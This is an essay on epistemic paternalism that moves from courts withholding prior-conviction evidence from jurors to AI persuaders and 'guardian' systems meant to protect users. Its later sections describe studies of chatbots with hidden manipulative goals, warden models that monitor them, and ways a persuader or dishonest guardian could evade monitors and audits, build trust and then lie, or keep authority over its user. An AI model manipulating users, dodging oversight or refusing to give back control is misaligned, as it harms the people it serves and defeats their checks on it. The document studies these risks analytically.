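Criminal courts regularly stop prosecutors from presenting true and relevant facts, a restriction that consumer law rarely places on sellers. If a man on trial for robbery has committed robbery before, the judge may keep this from the jurors because they might give it too much weight. Jurors are ordinary adults, so this practice may be the closest existing precedent for keeping persuasive material from adults generally.

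### What judges withhold

The earliest English jurors were witnesses who reported facts they already knew, according to *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001). American courts now expect jurors to learn the facts only from the evidence at trial, and the rules "blindfold" them to some information. Dufraimont (2008) finds withholding evidence counterintuitive, because people seem most likely to reach the truth by reasoning freely from everything available. The standard explanation for withholding it is that jurors are untrained and can't weigh every kind of evidence properly.

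*Evidence Law's Blind Spots* (Macleod, 2023) discusses a famous example, *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Prosecutors charged Old Chief with assault and with having a gun despite an earlier conviction for a serious crime. To prove the gun charge, they wanted to tell the jury that the earlier crime was a violent assault. The Supreme Court ruled that jurors should learn only that he had a conviction, because they might otherwise reason that a man who had been violent once had probably been violent again.

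American rules generally forbid that inference, but they have many exceptions. For instance, if a defendant testifies, the prosecutor can often ask about his past convictions. The judge may then tell jurors to treat a robbery conviction as a sign that the defendant might be lying, but not as a sign that he commits robberies. Bavli says in *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* that the exceptions have "all but swallowed the rule".

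### Goldman's argument and Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

The philosopher Alvin Goldman built a general argument on such rules in "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991). He considered the principle that anyone who controls evidence should pass on everything relevant that they can provide with little effort or expense. Courts deliberately break this principle, and Goldman thought they were sometimes right to. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes a passage in which Goldman says the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children.

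Goldman judged such practices by whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Withholding evidence can easily have the opposite effect, so he set conditions. According to Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Goldman required good grounds for thinking that whoever controls the evidence is an expert. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, add that he considered the controller's status and power, how much it controls, and citizens' rights. A judge who excludes one conviction from one trial does fairly well on these conditions, while a ministry that decides what newspapers may print does badly, even if it employs excellent experts.

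*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2013), the fullest defence of the view, starts from overconfidence. People see why others need help with their reasoning but tend to think they can do without it themselves. Offering help is therefore not enough, and someone will sometimes have to impose it.

As Croce explains the theory, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it restricts how someone inquires, without consulting her, in order to improve what she believes. To justify it, Ahlstrom-Vij requires two further things:

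- **Burden of proof.** Whoever interferes must have evidence that everyone affected is very likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives.
- **Alignment.** Other kinds of reasons, such as health or fairness, must also favour the interference, or at least not count against it.

A health department might make doctors use a statistical model because they overrate their own diagnoses. If studies show that doctors who use the model make fewer mistakes, the policy meets the burden of proof, and patients' health is a further reason for it. Ahlstrom-Vij admits that requiring alignment is too strict in some cases, because a large improvement in people's beliefs could outweigh a slight inconvenience.

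In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock raises a dilemma about why better beliefs matter. If they matter because they improve a person's life, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with anyone. Nobody would stop a man from reading a bad book about the pyramids just to spare him false beliefs about them.

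### What mock jurors do with a conviction

Psychologists have tested jurors' reasoning by giving volunteers an invented trial and changing one detail. In the many studies that Macleod reviews, volunteers who learned of an earlier conviction thought the defendant more likely to be guilty. Lesser misconduct had a similar effect. In one pair of studies, guilty verdicts rose when mock jurors learned that the defendant had lied to his employer and that someone had accused him of cruelty to animals. Evidence of his good deeds made no significant difference.

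Telling jurors not to draw the inference mostly fails. Macleod cites a research survey that discusses fifty published reports and a meta-analysis on the limited effect of such instructions. It isn't clear whether jurors can't follow the instruction or don't want to. Someone who thinks a burglar's record is obviously relevant may see no reason to ignore it. Either way, the failure supports exclusion, because Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof requires a judge to consider instructions as the milder alternative.

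But jurors also guess at what they haven't heard. Macleod ran experiments with 1,131 mock jurors, who read about a trial based on *Old Chief* in which the defendant was either Black or white. Their average judgments depended on how much they knew:

| What mock jurors knew | Black and white defendants compared |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a conviction | Equally likely to be guilty |
| A conviction, but not for what | Black defendant more likely to be guilty |
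| A conviction for a serious violent crime | Equally likely to be guilty |
| A conviction for a minor white-collar crime | Black defendant more likely to be guilty |

When participants learned that the crime was violent, their estimates rose more for the white defendant. This suggests that they had already imagined something violent in the Black defendant's past. In an earlier study by Maeder and Hunt, evidence of bad character raised estimates of a white defendant's guilt but hardly changed those for a Black defendant. That result fits this explanation but adds little support, because the study had only about 21 students in each group.

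People make similar guesses about other withheld information. Macleod cites research showing that jurors who hear nothing about insurance often assume the defendant has it. Some American laws forbid employers to ask job applicants about convictions. These laws have helped people with convictions find work, but they have also tended to increase discrimination against young Black men, apparently because employers use race to guess who has a conviction.

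The ruling in *Old Chief* therefore seems to be the worst of the available options, at least for racial fairness. Macleod concludes that jurors should ideally hear nothing about a prior conviction. Under Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition, fairness to Black defendants counts against telling jurors that a defendant has a conviction but not what it was for, even if doing so made the average verdict slightly more accurate.

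### Whether exclusion makes verdicts more accurate

Nobody seems to have demonstrated that hearing about a defendant's prior conviction leads jurors to the wrong verdict. A mock trial can show that the prior conviction influences people, but not whether it leads them to the wrong verdict, because an invented defendant is neither guilty nor innocent. In real trials, researchers rarely have an independent way to find out who was guilty.

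Jurors may be right to be influenced by a defendant's past conviction, because people who have committed robbery may be more likely to commit it again. In *Legitimizing Character Evidence*, Sevier (2019) objects that defenders of the ban on character evidence assume without empirical proof that jurors would overvalue it, and suggests that lawmakers consider lifting the ban.

An example with invented numbers shows what a defender of exclusion would have to prove. Suppose the other evidence makes a juror 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, and guilty defendants are twice as likely as innocent ones to have a similar prior conviction. If she hears about the conviction, she should become 67% sure. If she overreacts and treats guilty defendants as ten times as likely to have one, she becomes 91% sure, which is 24 points too high. If the judge keeps the conviction from her, she stays at 50%,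 which is 17 points too low, so exclusion leaves her closer to the correct estimate. But if she overreacts only slightly and treats guilty defendants as three times as likely to have one, she reaches 75%, which is 8 points too high, and would do better to hear it. In this example, exclusion improves her estimate only if she treats the ratio as more than five to one.

Excluding evidence might also help by saving jurors' attention. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, built a mathematical model in which jurors find evidence tiring to process. In their model, a judge can sometimes make verdicts more accurate by removing informative evidence. For example, a juror who hears about an old burglary might not bother to work through three days of phone records that would settle the case. The model offers a possible explanation of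 the exclusion rule but doesn't show that the rule works.

The legal scholars Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen think the rule makes little difference, because jurors can generally work out which defendants have a record whether or not anyone mentions it. Macleod rejects this as contrary to the experiments, but cites a finding that supports part of it. Defendants with a record often choose not to testify so that the prosecutor can't bring it up. Jurors may then hold their silence against them about as much as they would have held the record.

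Prior convictions influence jurors, and telling jurors to ignore them doesn't help much, but no one has met Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof for excluding them, the practice that inspired the theory. Courts can still defend the rule on other grounds. Many people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If the juror in the example convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, she acquits when she doesn't hear of the prior conviction or weighs it correctly, but convicts when she overreacts to it. Excluding it would protect an innocent defendant even if it didn't make jurors' estimates more accurate on average.

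### Disrespect, and reasons that a listener can't assess

Withholding evidence might wrong jurors even if it improved their verdicts. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist puts her own judgment in place of someone else's, believing hers to be better. How wrong it is depends partly on which of three abilities she interferes with. His example is a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to keep him from drinking:

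- She could hide alcohol from him so thoroughly that he never considers drinking. This interferes with his power of *recognition*, his ability to see something as an option worth considering.
- She could exaggerate the dangers, which interferes with *discrimination*, his ability to compare his options and choose.
- If he has already decided not to drink, she could conceal a friend's invitation to a bar. This interferes with *satisfaction*, his ability to carry out his own decision.

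Cholbi considers the first the hardest to justify and the last the easiest, because the first leaves him the least say over who he becomes. Excluding evidence from a trial is fairly mild by this standard. The judge influences how jurors weigh the case, but the verdict doesn't decide how they will live their own lives. Bernal and Axtell add that people who accept the role of juror accept its restrictions, much as scientists agree not to know which patients received the real drug.

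Cholbi's account also explains why arguing with someone normally isn't paternalistic. A woman who gives her brother reasons to stop smoking wants him to decide by his own judgment, and he gets the chance to show that it is sound. But Cholbi accepts an exception proposed by the philosopher George Tsai. Someone who gives many reasons while pressing for a quick decision leaves the other person no chance to think them over, and so may show little respect for that person's judgment.

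The exception matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a health assistant wants a man to start taking a drug for his own good. It describes forty studies in ten minutes, and he agrees. He could not assess any of them, and the assistant could have persuaded him against the drug just as easily. It gave him reasons, but his agreement didn't depend on his judgment, so Cholbi's explanation of why giving reasons is respectful doesn't apply. If listeners accept false claims about unfamiliar subjects almost as often as true ones, as some trials suggest, such cases could be fairly common.

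Still, it isn't always disrespectful to give people reasons they can't check for themselves. Most patients can't check what their doctor says about a drug, but they can reasonably rely on her if they have some way to judge whether she is trustworthy, and she can answer their questions or send them to a colleague. The assistant could do the same by naming the two studies that matter most and suggesting that he show them to a pharmacist. If it were acting to earn a commission from the manufacturer, this would not be paternalism, because it would not be acting for his good.

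Cholbi argues that people whose judgment is demonstrably poor can still claim deference to it if they meet a minimum standard of competence, because respect requires setting aside much of what one knows about other people's weaknesses. He compares this to a judge's duty to disregard hearsay. Interfering with someone below the minimum is no longer paternalism in his sense, but it still needs a justification, such as restoring the person's ability to reason. The man with the forty studies would regain that ability if the assistant slowed down, whereas blocking everything it said about the drug would leave him no better at judging the next claim.

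Applying one rule to everybody may be disrespectful in another way. *Paternalism at a Distance* discusses the political philosopher Jonathan Quong's argument that general paternalistic policies don't account for differences between people. A rule that shields all adults from a flawed argument also shields a statistician who could quickly spot the flaw. But testing everyone first would require the close inspection that Cholbi considers disrespectful.

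### Who controls the evidence, and who gets to practise

*Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) describes how courts often relax the rules of evidence when a judge decides the facts, on the theory that judges reason more objectively than jurors. But a judge has to hear about a defendant's prior conviction before she can exclude it, so if she decides the case alone, the defendant has to rely on her ability to disregard it. Officials who screened arguments from AI systems would likewise have to read the most persuasive ones before deciding whether to block them.

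Expertise doesn't make someone good at deciding what others should hear. Croce imagines a brilliant mathematics professor who tells a student to work through a famous problem as though nobody had solved it. A week later, meaning to help, she tells him the solution, which gives him a true belief but ruins the exercise. Croce concludes that a good controller also has to understand what the particular person needs. A judge can try to do this for a dozen jurors, which isn't possible for a national agency dealing with fifty million adults.

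A controller may also abuse its position. In a chapter that Bernal and Axtell summarise, Lee Basham argues that governments use crises to justify censorship and manipulation, and that democracy does not effectively constrain them. Mill trusted colonial officials, but people who judge others unready often benefit from that judgment. Some supporters of epistemic paternalism are less worried. Another chapter in the same book argues that Facebook's efforts against fake news are paternalistic but morally permissible.

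Jurors lose little practice in judging evidence when a court withholds some of it, because a trial is a small part of their lives. People who never met a misleading argument would lose much more. Bernal and Axtell report the worry that epistemic paternalism could produce the incompetence it is meant to correct. Pritchard has argued in reply that a small loss of autonomy now can lead to more autonomy later, and Croce gives the example of a teacher who withholds a method so that a student learns to reason. This reply works only when the restriction gives people something to practise on, which a permanent filter would not.

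### Mill's argument about infallibility

Mill's objection that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility doesn't quite fit a judge who excludes evidence of a defendant's earlier conviction. She accepts that the conviction is genuine and lets the prosecutor go on arguing that the defendant is guilty. She only has to believe that jurors would misuse this one fact.

She could be wrong about that too, and Macleod's experiments suggest that the Supreme Court was partly wrong about it in *Old Chief*. But Macleod could find the mistake because the court published its reasons and researchers could show the excluded information to volunteers. Blasi (2024) explains in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* that Mill thought people may act on an opinion only because others remain free to disprove it. If a rule's workings were hidden, no one could find out that it was mistaken.

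### A filter for every adult

Suppose a government agency tests the arguments that AI systems use to persuade the public, and requires companies to block any argument that leaves most listeners with less accurate beliefs. It does this for all adults, without asking them. The jury is the obvious precedent, but Peters points out in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment* that American law tightly restricts speech meant to influence a court, while giving its strongest protection to political speech. Five features of a trial help explain the difference, and the agency's filter would lack most of them.

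Jurors answer essentially one question, so a judge can ask how a fact would affect that answer. Outside court, people use the same argument for many purposes. A misleading argument against a vaccine might include a true account of how a regulator ignored complaints. Blocking the argument could improve people's beliefs about the vaccine but keep them from learning something important about the regulator.

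A trial is also adversarial. Lawyers for both sides know what the judge is excluding and can argue about it while the jury is out of the room. An AI system may compose an argument for one person in a private conversation, and if the filter blocks it, there may be nobody to defend it. The agency could appoint advocates for blocked arguments, which would help, but they could not examine millions of them.

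The rules of evidence are public, and once a trial is over, newspapers can usually report what the jurors didn't hear. The agency could likewise publish its criteria and test results. If it also published the arguments it had blocked, the public could check its work, but the people it wanted to protect could read them too. If it kept them secret, people would probably guess their contents, as jurors do with excluded evidence, and might imagine something more damaging than the actual arguments.

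A defendant can appeal, as Old Chief did when he took his objection to the Supreme Court and won. But a woman can't appeal the filter's decision to block an argument if she never learns about it. A notice that the assistant had withheld an argument would fix this, particularly if she could then ask to see the argument. That option would make the filter much less paternalistic, and it would start to resemble a warning label.

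Finally, a juror's mistake harms someone else. Pritchard accepts the jury as a genuine example of epistemic paternalism, but notes that defendants benefit from it more than jurors do. On Mill's definition it may not be paternalism at all, because a court that keeps a juror from sending an innocent man to prison is preventing harm to another person, which the liberty principle allows. If a chatbot talks someone into buying the wrong mattress, the harm falls on the buyer. The best-known example of justified epistemic paternalism therefore gives little support to shielding adults for their own good.

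Voting is different, because a misled voter helps to choose a government for everyone. The comparison with jurors holds here, and the liberty principle would not rule out a filter. But Blasi explains that Mill gave what he called "thought and discussion" absolute protection, even when it harms others. Mill wrote that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, though the authorities may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Blasi thinks the difference is that the newspaper contributes to discussion, while the person shouting to the mob instigates an attack. Mill believed that discussion as a whole does so much good that officials should not weigh the harm of each opinion.

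That may be harder to believe of online discussion. Blasi notes that companies choose what people see there to win clicks, and that speakers can drown out an opponent by flooding the debate with messages. He doesn't think deliberate disinformation is a problem for Mill's position, because it falls outside protected discussion. Flooding is harder to deal with because people can do it with sincere and even accurate opinions. Blasi thinks the only remedy consistent with Mill is probably for audiences to resist, and that people don't develop the strength of character to do so if others shield them from dangerous ideas. He concludes that open-mindedness is most important when it is hardest to achieve.

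This is a good argument against the filter, which would decide for people which arguments they meet, but it is less convincing as a reason to allow flooding. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI had no advantage over coached debaters, so a limit on speed and length might achieve much of what resistance is supposed to. Mill wanted public disapproval, not the law, to deal with unfair argument, and Blasi suggests this was because courts are too slow and clumsy to judge such things as candour. An inspector can measure the length of a message without judging anyone's candour or opinions. Under such a limit, a chatbot could still give a voter every argument it has about immigration, though this might take much longer.

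## An AI system as a guardian against other persuaders

A government filter would decide for every adult at once. AI could also protect people one at a time, if each person had a system of her own to help her deal with the others. Suppose that the retired teacher whose assistant talked her into moving her savings has a second AI system on her tablet. It could protect her in at least three ways:

- As an adviser, it would tell her that the assistant's figures about failing banks are wrong, and leave the decision to her.
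- As a filter, it would block whatever she had asked it to block, such as investment offers after nine in the evening. She could change the settings or remove it.
- As a guardian, it would stop the transfer even while she was telling it to go ahead.

A filter and a guardian might block the same message, but only the guardian could refuse to unblock it.

### Advisers that researchers have tested

The recent prototypes are mostly advisers. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a conversation and privately messages the user when it detects manipulation, but can't block anything. In the trial, 120 participants each made four decisions, such as which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the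 time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

When the AI was honest, however, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, for instance, the warden treated an honest adviser's interest in high expected returns as possible manipulation, which reinforced some participants' worries about risk.

Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulative systems are. On these figures, a warden prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative system and causes about 9 in every 100 with an honest one. If all bad decisions were equally harmful, a warden would do more harm than good unless at least a fifth of conversations were with manipulative systems. Someone might still want one for large investments, where falling for a fraud costs far more than missing a good offer.

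Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a browser tool in which an animated dog warns people when a chatbot uses tactics such as flattering them or favouring a brand. Among 150 participants, immediate warnings cut how often people followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a reply to each warning had no clear benefit, and neither did explaining the tactics beforehand.

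The largest effect comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface labels manipulative replies, highlights the relevant phrase, and explains the tactic and the hidden aim. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. Beliefs shifted 78% less among those who saw the labels.

But the researchers had made the chatbot plan its tactics before writing, and they used those plans to make the interface's labels. A real adviser would have only the conversation to go on. When Smith and colleagues asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore better evidence of what accurate warnings could do than of what an adviser could achieve now.

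People may get some of this benefit without an AI adviser. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a political conversation gave people some protection in two studies. Warnings don't always work, though. Labels on sponsored books made little difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

### Whether the help improves judgement

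A person can make better decisions with an adviser without getting better at judging for themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also let participants flag anything that seemed manipulative, and 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative messages. The immediate warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Perhaps they just followed the adviser's suggestions, which would protect them only as long as they had a good adviser.

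*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Talking to an AI made people believe misinformation less but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more interested in whether people get what they would want if they were well informed. His *Brave New World?* (2025) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome poor information and biases while leaving them free to choose. His *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that such systems could respect autonomy and dignity even if the law required them.

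Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that Mill valued choosing partly because it exercises judgement, which weakens without use. A woman who accepts a choice engine's good advice for ten years keeps every option but may lose the ability to assess them. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on an exam they took without it.

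This objection is weak for many ordinary purchases. Most people don't want to become good judges of home insurance, and they lose little by leaving that to someone else. The objection is stronger for the ability to judge advice, because a person needs that ability to tell whether her adviser still deserves her trust.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, suggests that AI might preserve people's own judgement by working like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't push her towards the tutor's own answers. On his account, people own a judgement if it would survive the questions they ought to be able to answer about it. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. For example, a hungry man in a hurry might order from the most popular restaurant because a food-ordering app has made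 him afraid of missing out. He wouldn't stand by that reason if he thought about it, so the app has interfered with his judgement even though every restaurant was still available.

A tutor of this kind might ask the teacher what she would live on if the scheme failed, and whether anyone who earns nothing from the sale has looked at it. She could ask herself the same questions next time. But whoever picks the questions can steer the answer. A system that asked only about the scheme's risks, and never about the risks of keeping the money where it is, might move her as effectively as a sales pitch. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own view guides the choice of questions. As safeguards, he proposes that people should own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and be able to choose among competing products, though they would still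 need some way to choose well.

### The regress of trust

Choosing well is especially difficult when a person can't judge the arguments herself. The problem arises in four steps:

1. An AI persuader can convince the teacher of false claims about as easily as true ones.
2. To protect her reliably, a second system has to understand the persuader's arguments and explain to her what is wrong with them, at least as convincingly as the persuader defends them.
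3. A system that can do this can also convince her of false claims, including the claim that it is trustworthy.
4. Her confidence in it is therefore no evidence that it deserves her confidence.

Adding a third system to check the second would raise the same doubt. She needs a reason to trust the guardian other than how convincing it is.

The second step may be too strong, because exposing a trick can be easier than performing one. Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The manipulative model succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. This fell to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The human trial also used an older, weaker model as the warden. If weak guardians work, the regress stops early, because a system no cleverer than the teacher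 can't easily talk her into trusting it.

However, language models are an imperfect substitute for people. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well. A cleverer persuader might also prepare for the warden by telling the teacher in advance that banks pay for security software that calls every good investment a fraud. The warden's warning would then seem to confirm what the persuader had said.

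Restricting what a guardian can write would also limit its power. Jones and colleagues compared conversations with AI advisers to bare statements of the AI's recommended answer. The conversations were much more persuasive, but a good track record raised people's trust in the bare statements about as much. A guardian that could send only a short, fixed warning would therefore have less power to mislead its user, who could still learn whether its warnings were reliable. But the user would lose the explanation, and simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a warning's content adds to its effect.

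### Track records, rivals, audits and consent

People often trust experts because of their results. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time, far more often than a consistently inaccurate one. So people can learn which system to trust without being able to judge its arguments, as long as someone tells them the correct answers.

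A good record can also make a later lie more effective. In the first of these experiments, 24 participants had four conversations with an accurate adviser, which then argued for a false answer to a question they were unsure about. They moved roughly 46 points towards its answer on the researchers' measure of confidence, about as far as the whole group with accurate advisers did. A dishonest guardian could be right about every small question and lie about the teacher's savings. To prevent this, testers would have to mix in questions that the guardian couldn't recognise as tests.

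Several rival guardians would make a single lie harder to get away with. If each of three guardians misses one manipulative conversation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same conversation only once in a thousand. But if they were trained on the same data and share a flaw that makes them all miss the same one in twenty, adding a fourth might not help.

Even someone who couldn't tell which guardian was right could treat disagreement among them as a reason to wait. But competition could reward guardians for being pleasant. A guardian that told the teacher how shrewd she was might sell better than one that told her she was making a mistake. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Participants in the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages, yet followed the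 advice in 77% of those cases.

Even without matching the guardian's abilities, outside auditors could check some things, such as who pays for it and whether it earns commission. They could also read a random sample of its conversations, if users agreed. If a guardian misled people in one out of 100 conversations, an auditor who read 200 would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one example. If it did so in one out of 10,000, the chance would be only 2%. These figures assume that the auditor would recognise the deception, which is uncertain.

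Advance consent gives the teacher some control that doesn't depend on judging arguments. While she is calm and hasn't yet met the persuader, she could tell a filter to delay large transfers for a week, even if she later demands otherwise. This works best if people do it early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally for building AI tools for reasoning and decision advice before far more powerful systems arrive.

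She should also be able to change her mind, but a persuasive guardian could talk her out of dismissing it. To guard against this, her consent could expire every year, and she could decide whether to renew it after a month without the guardian. Ancient Rome similarly limited its emergency dictators to at most six months in power.

No single one of these safeguards is enough, but they have different weaknesses. To defeat them all, a guardian would have to lie rarely, fool its rivals, get past the auditors and stay persuasive after a month's absence. That would be hard for anything like current systems, but a system far beyond human ability might manage it.

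### When it is rational to defer to an AI

Even with a trustworthy guardian, the teacher has to decide how much weight to give its advice. If the guardian is right 90% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, she will apparently do best by always following it. Philosophers use the term preemptionism for letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI. He thinks AI systems seem more infallible than they are, often give no reasons that a user can examine, and can shape what people see without their noticing. He would treat an AI's verdict as one strong reason among others. By default a person should defer to a system with a proven advantage, but she should hold back if any of four things is true:

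- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

These conditions are sensible for a doctor who uses AI to read X-rays, because an X-ray isn't trying to influence her. A persuader could exploit the last two. It could present itself as the reliable authority that disagrees, and give the teacher reasons her guardian hasn't considered. She would then stop deferring to the guardian when she most needed protection. Lange suggests putting new reasons to the AI and asking for another assessment, which would help here if the teacher did this before sending any money.

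Lange also thinks that few current systems meet his requirements and that narrow medical tools come closest. Detecting manipulation is a much less settled task than detecting a tumour. If two researchers agree only moderately about which replies are manipulative, nobody can yet say with much precision how often a guardian identifies manipulation correctly.

### Whether a friendly guardian would still be a master

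Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living with a friendly superintelligence would still be unfree, which suggests a problem even for a guardian that passed every test and really cared about the person it protected. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are free only if nobody dominates them. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A democratic government can avoid dominating its citizens because they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it.

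A superintelligence could defeat any such challenge. A friendly one wouldn't want to harm anyone, but nothing else would stop it. Sparrow compares people in this position to the pets of a kind owner. They would always have a reason to please the AI, so they couldn't deal with it as equals. He thinks a real risk of creating superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

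Sparrow's argument applies to any superintelligence, whether or not it is anyone's guardian. A persuader that could change the teacher's mind at will would also dominate her, since Pettit counts manipulation as a kind of interference. If such persuaders already existed, a guardian she could dismiss might leave her less dominated than she would be without one. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a guardian she couldn't dismiss.

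Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated isn't always bad. He points out that people couldn't control or overthrow God either. By Sparrow's reasoning, they should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, but many people who value freedom hope that God does.

Luck then imagines two futures in which technology corrupts humanity, and people decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxury. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the other, the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as possible without preventing the right kind of agent from interfering when it should.

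The example is convincing, but the AI in it is protecting the aliens, and Mill's liberty principle already allows force to prevent harm to others. Luck's other example, in which someone stops a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, also involves preventing harm to another person. Neither example shows that a guardian may overrule the teacher for her own good.

Luck comes closest to this in an argument he borrows from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and closeness with their parents. Luck says children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. He notes that someone could argue that humans, compared with a superintelligence, are too immature to govern themselves, but he does not argue this himself.

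### Governing across a very large gap

Luck's position also requires people to recognise the right kind of agent, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always taken this ability for granted, assuming that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can judge a government's reasons only if they can follow them, and can contest its decisions only if they can tell when it is abusing its power.

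Rost's example of a manageable gap is a central bank. Most legislators know less than its economists, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If the bank's reasoning is hard to follow, the other checks still work. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers being able to evaluate what the AI is doing.

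Even judging the AI by its results would become difficult. It might change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. On a small scale, if the teacher had a guardian for ten years and never lost any money, she couldn't tell whether it had protected her from fraud or nobody had tried to defraud her.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI might solve the first problem, but solving the second would require a new theory of what makes authority legitimate.

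Parents can have legitimate authority over small children even though their minds aren't comparable, but other adults understand what parents are doing and can step in when they do it badly. If a superhuman guardian treated its ward badly, perhaps only another AI system would understand what was wrong. Rost considers a single AI with binding authority, and allows that several systems checking one another could change some of his conclusions. His argument matters most for a guardian with power over the user and least for an adviser the user can ignore.

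### An AI that acts like a parent

Some people hope that a superintelligence would treat humanity as a good parent treats a child. It would let people make small mistakes, prevent disastrous ones, and withdraw its help as they became more capable. This approach has an advantage over an AI that simply obeys, which would carry out a foolish order as readily as a wise one. It also has an advantage over permanent guardianship, because the goal is for people to manage without a guardian.

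One objection is that adults, unlike children, may have no further maturity to reach. They would not catch up with a superintelligence, so an AI that kept its power until they did would keep it forever, and it could sincerely describe that power as temporary the whole time. *Brave New Nudge* quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a mild, protective power that would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but instead tries to keep them "fixed irrevocably in childhood".

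A defender could reply that people don't need to catch up with AI, just as chess pupils don't need to beat their teacher before they can play without her help. Adults might only need to learn when to be suspicious, when to wait and whom to ask, and a society might develop better habits and institutions for dealing with AI. This is a reasonable hope, but there is little evidence for it so far. Warnings can help people while they are talking to a persuader, but the studies of AI dialogues and of students using ChatGPT suggest that people who get assistance don't automatically learn to manage without it.

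The proposal would be more credible if the AI had to return authority on a fixed schedule. Researchers could test every year how well people resist persuasion without their guardian. The guardian would have less to do as people improved. If they didn't improve, it would have failed as a teacher, and that failure shouldn't entitle it to keep its power. Otherwise it would benefit from keeping people helpless, as Mill's colonial officials benefited from finding that Indians were not yet ready for self-government.

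### What the liberty principle allows

An adviser is clearly consistent with the liberty principle, because Mill expected people to reason with one another about their mistakes. He also thought the state could make sellers label poisons, since a buyer can't wish not to know that something is poisonous. By the same reasoning, the state could require a notice when an assistant earns commission on what it recommends. Mill's allowance for reasoning with people would not cover an adviser that manipulated its user, however good its intentions.

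A filter is also consistent with the principle if the person chooses it and can remove it. A delay on removing it is harder to justify, but a week's delay seems acceptable if the teacher has asked for it. The filter will sometimes go against what she wants at that moment, but it will be following her own instructions, and she can get rid of it within a week.

Giving an AI guardian irrevocable authority would conflict with Mill's view of liberty. Mill denied that anyone could sell himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", and he doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. A person who gave an AI permanent authority over what she reads and whom she talks to would be making a similar bargain, even if the AI treated her well.

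Without her consent, a guardian could do little more than Mill's official at the bridge. It could hold the transfer long enough to make sure she knew the bank figures were false, or until any panic had passed. If she then understood the danger and still wanted to invest, it would have to let her. To keep refusing, it would need the maturity exception, and someone else would have to establish that the exception applied to her.
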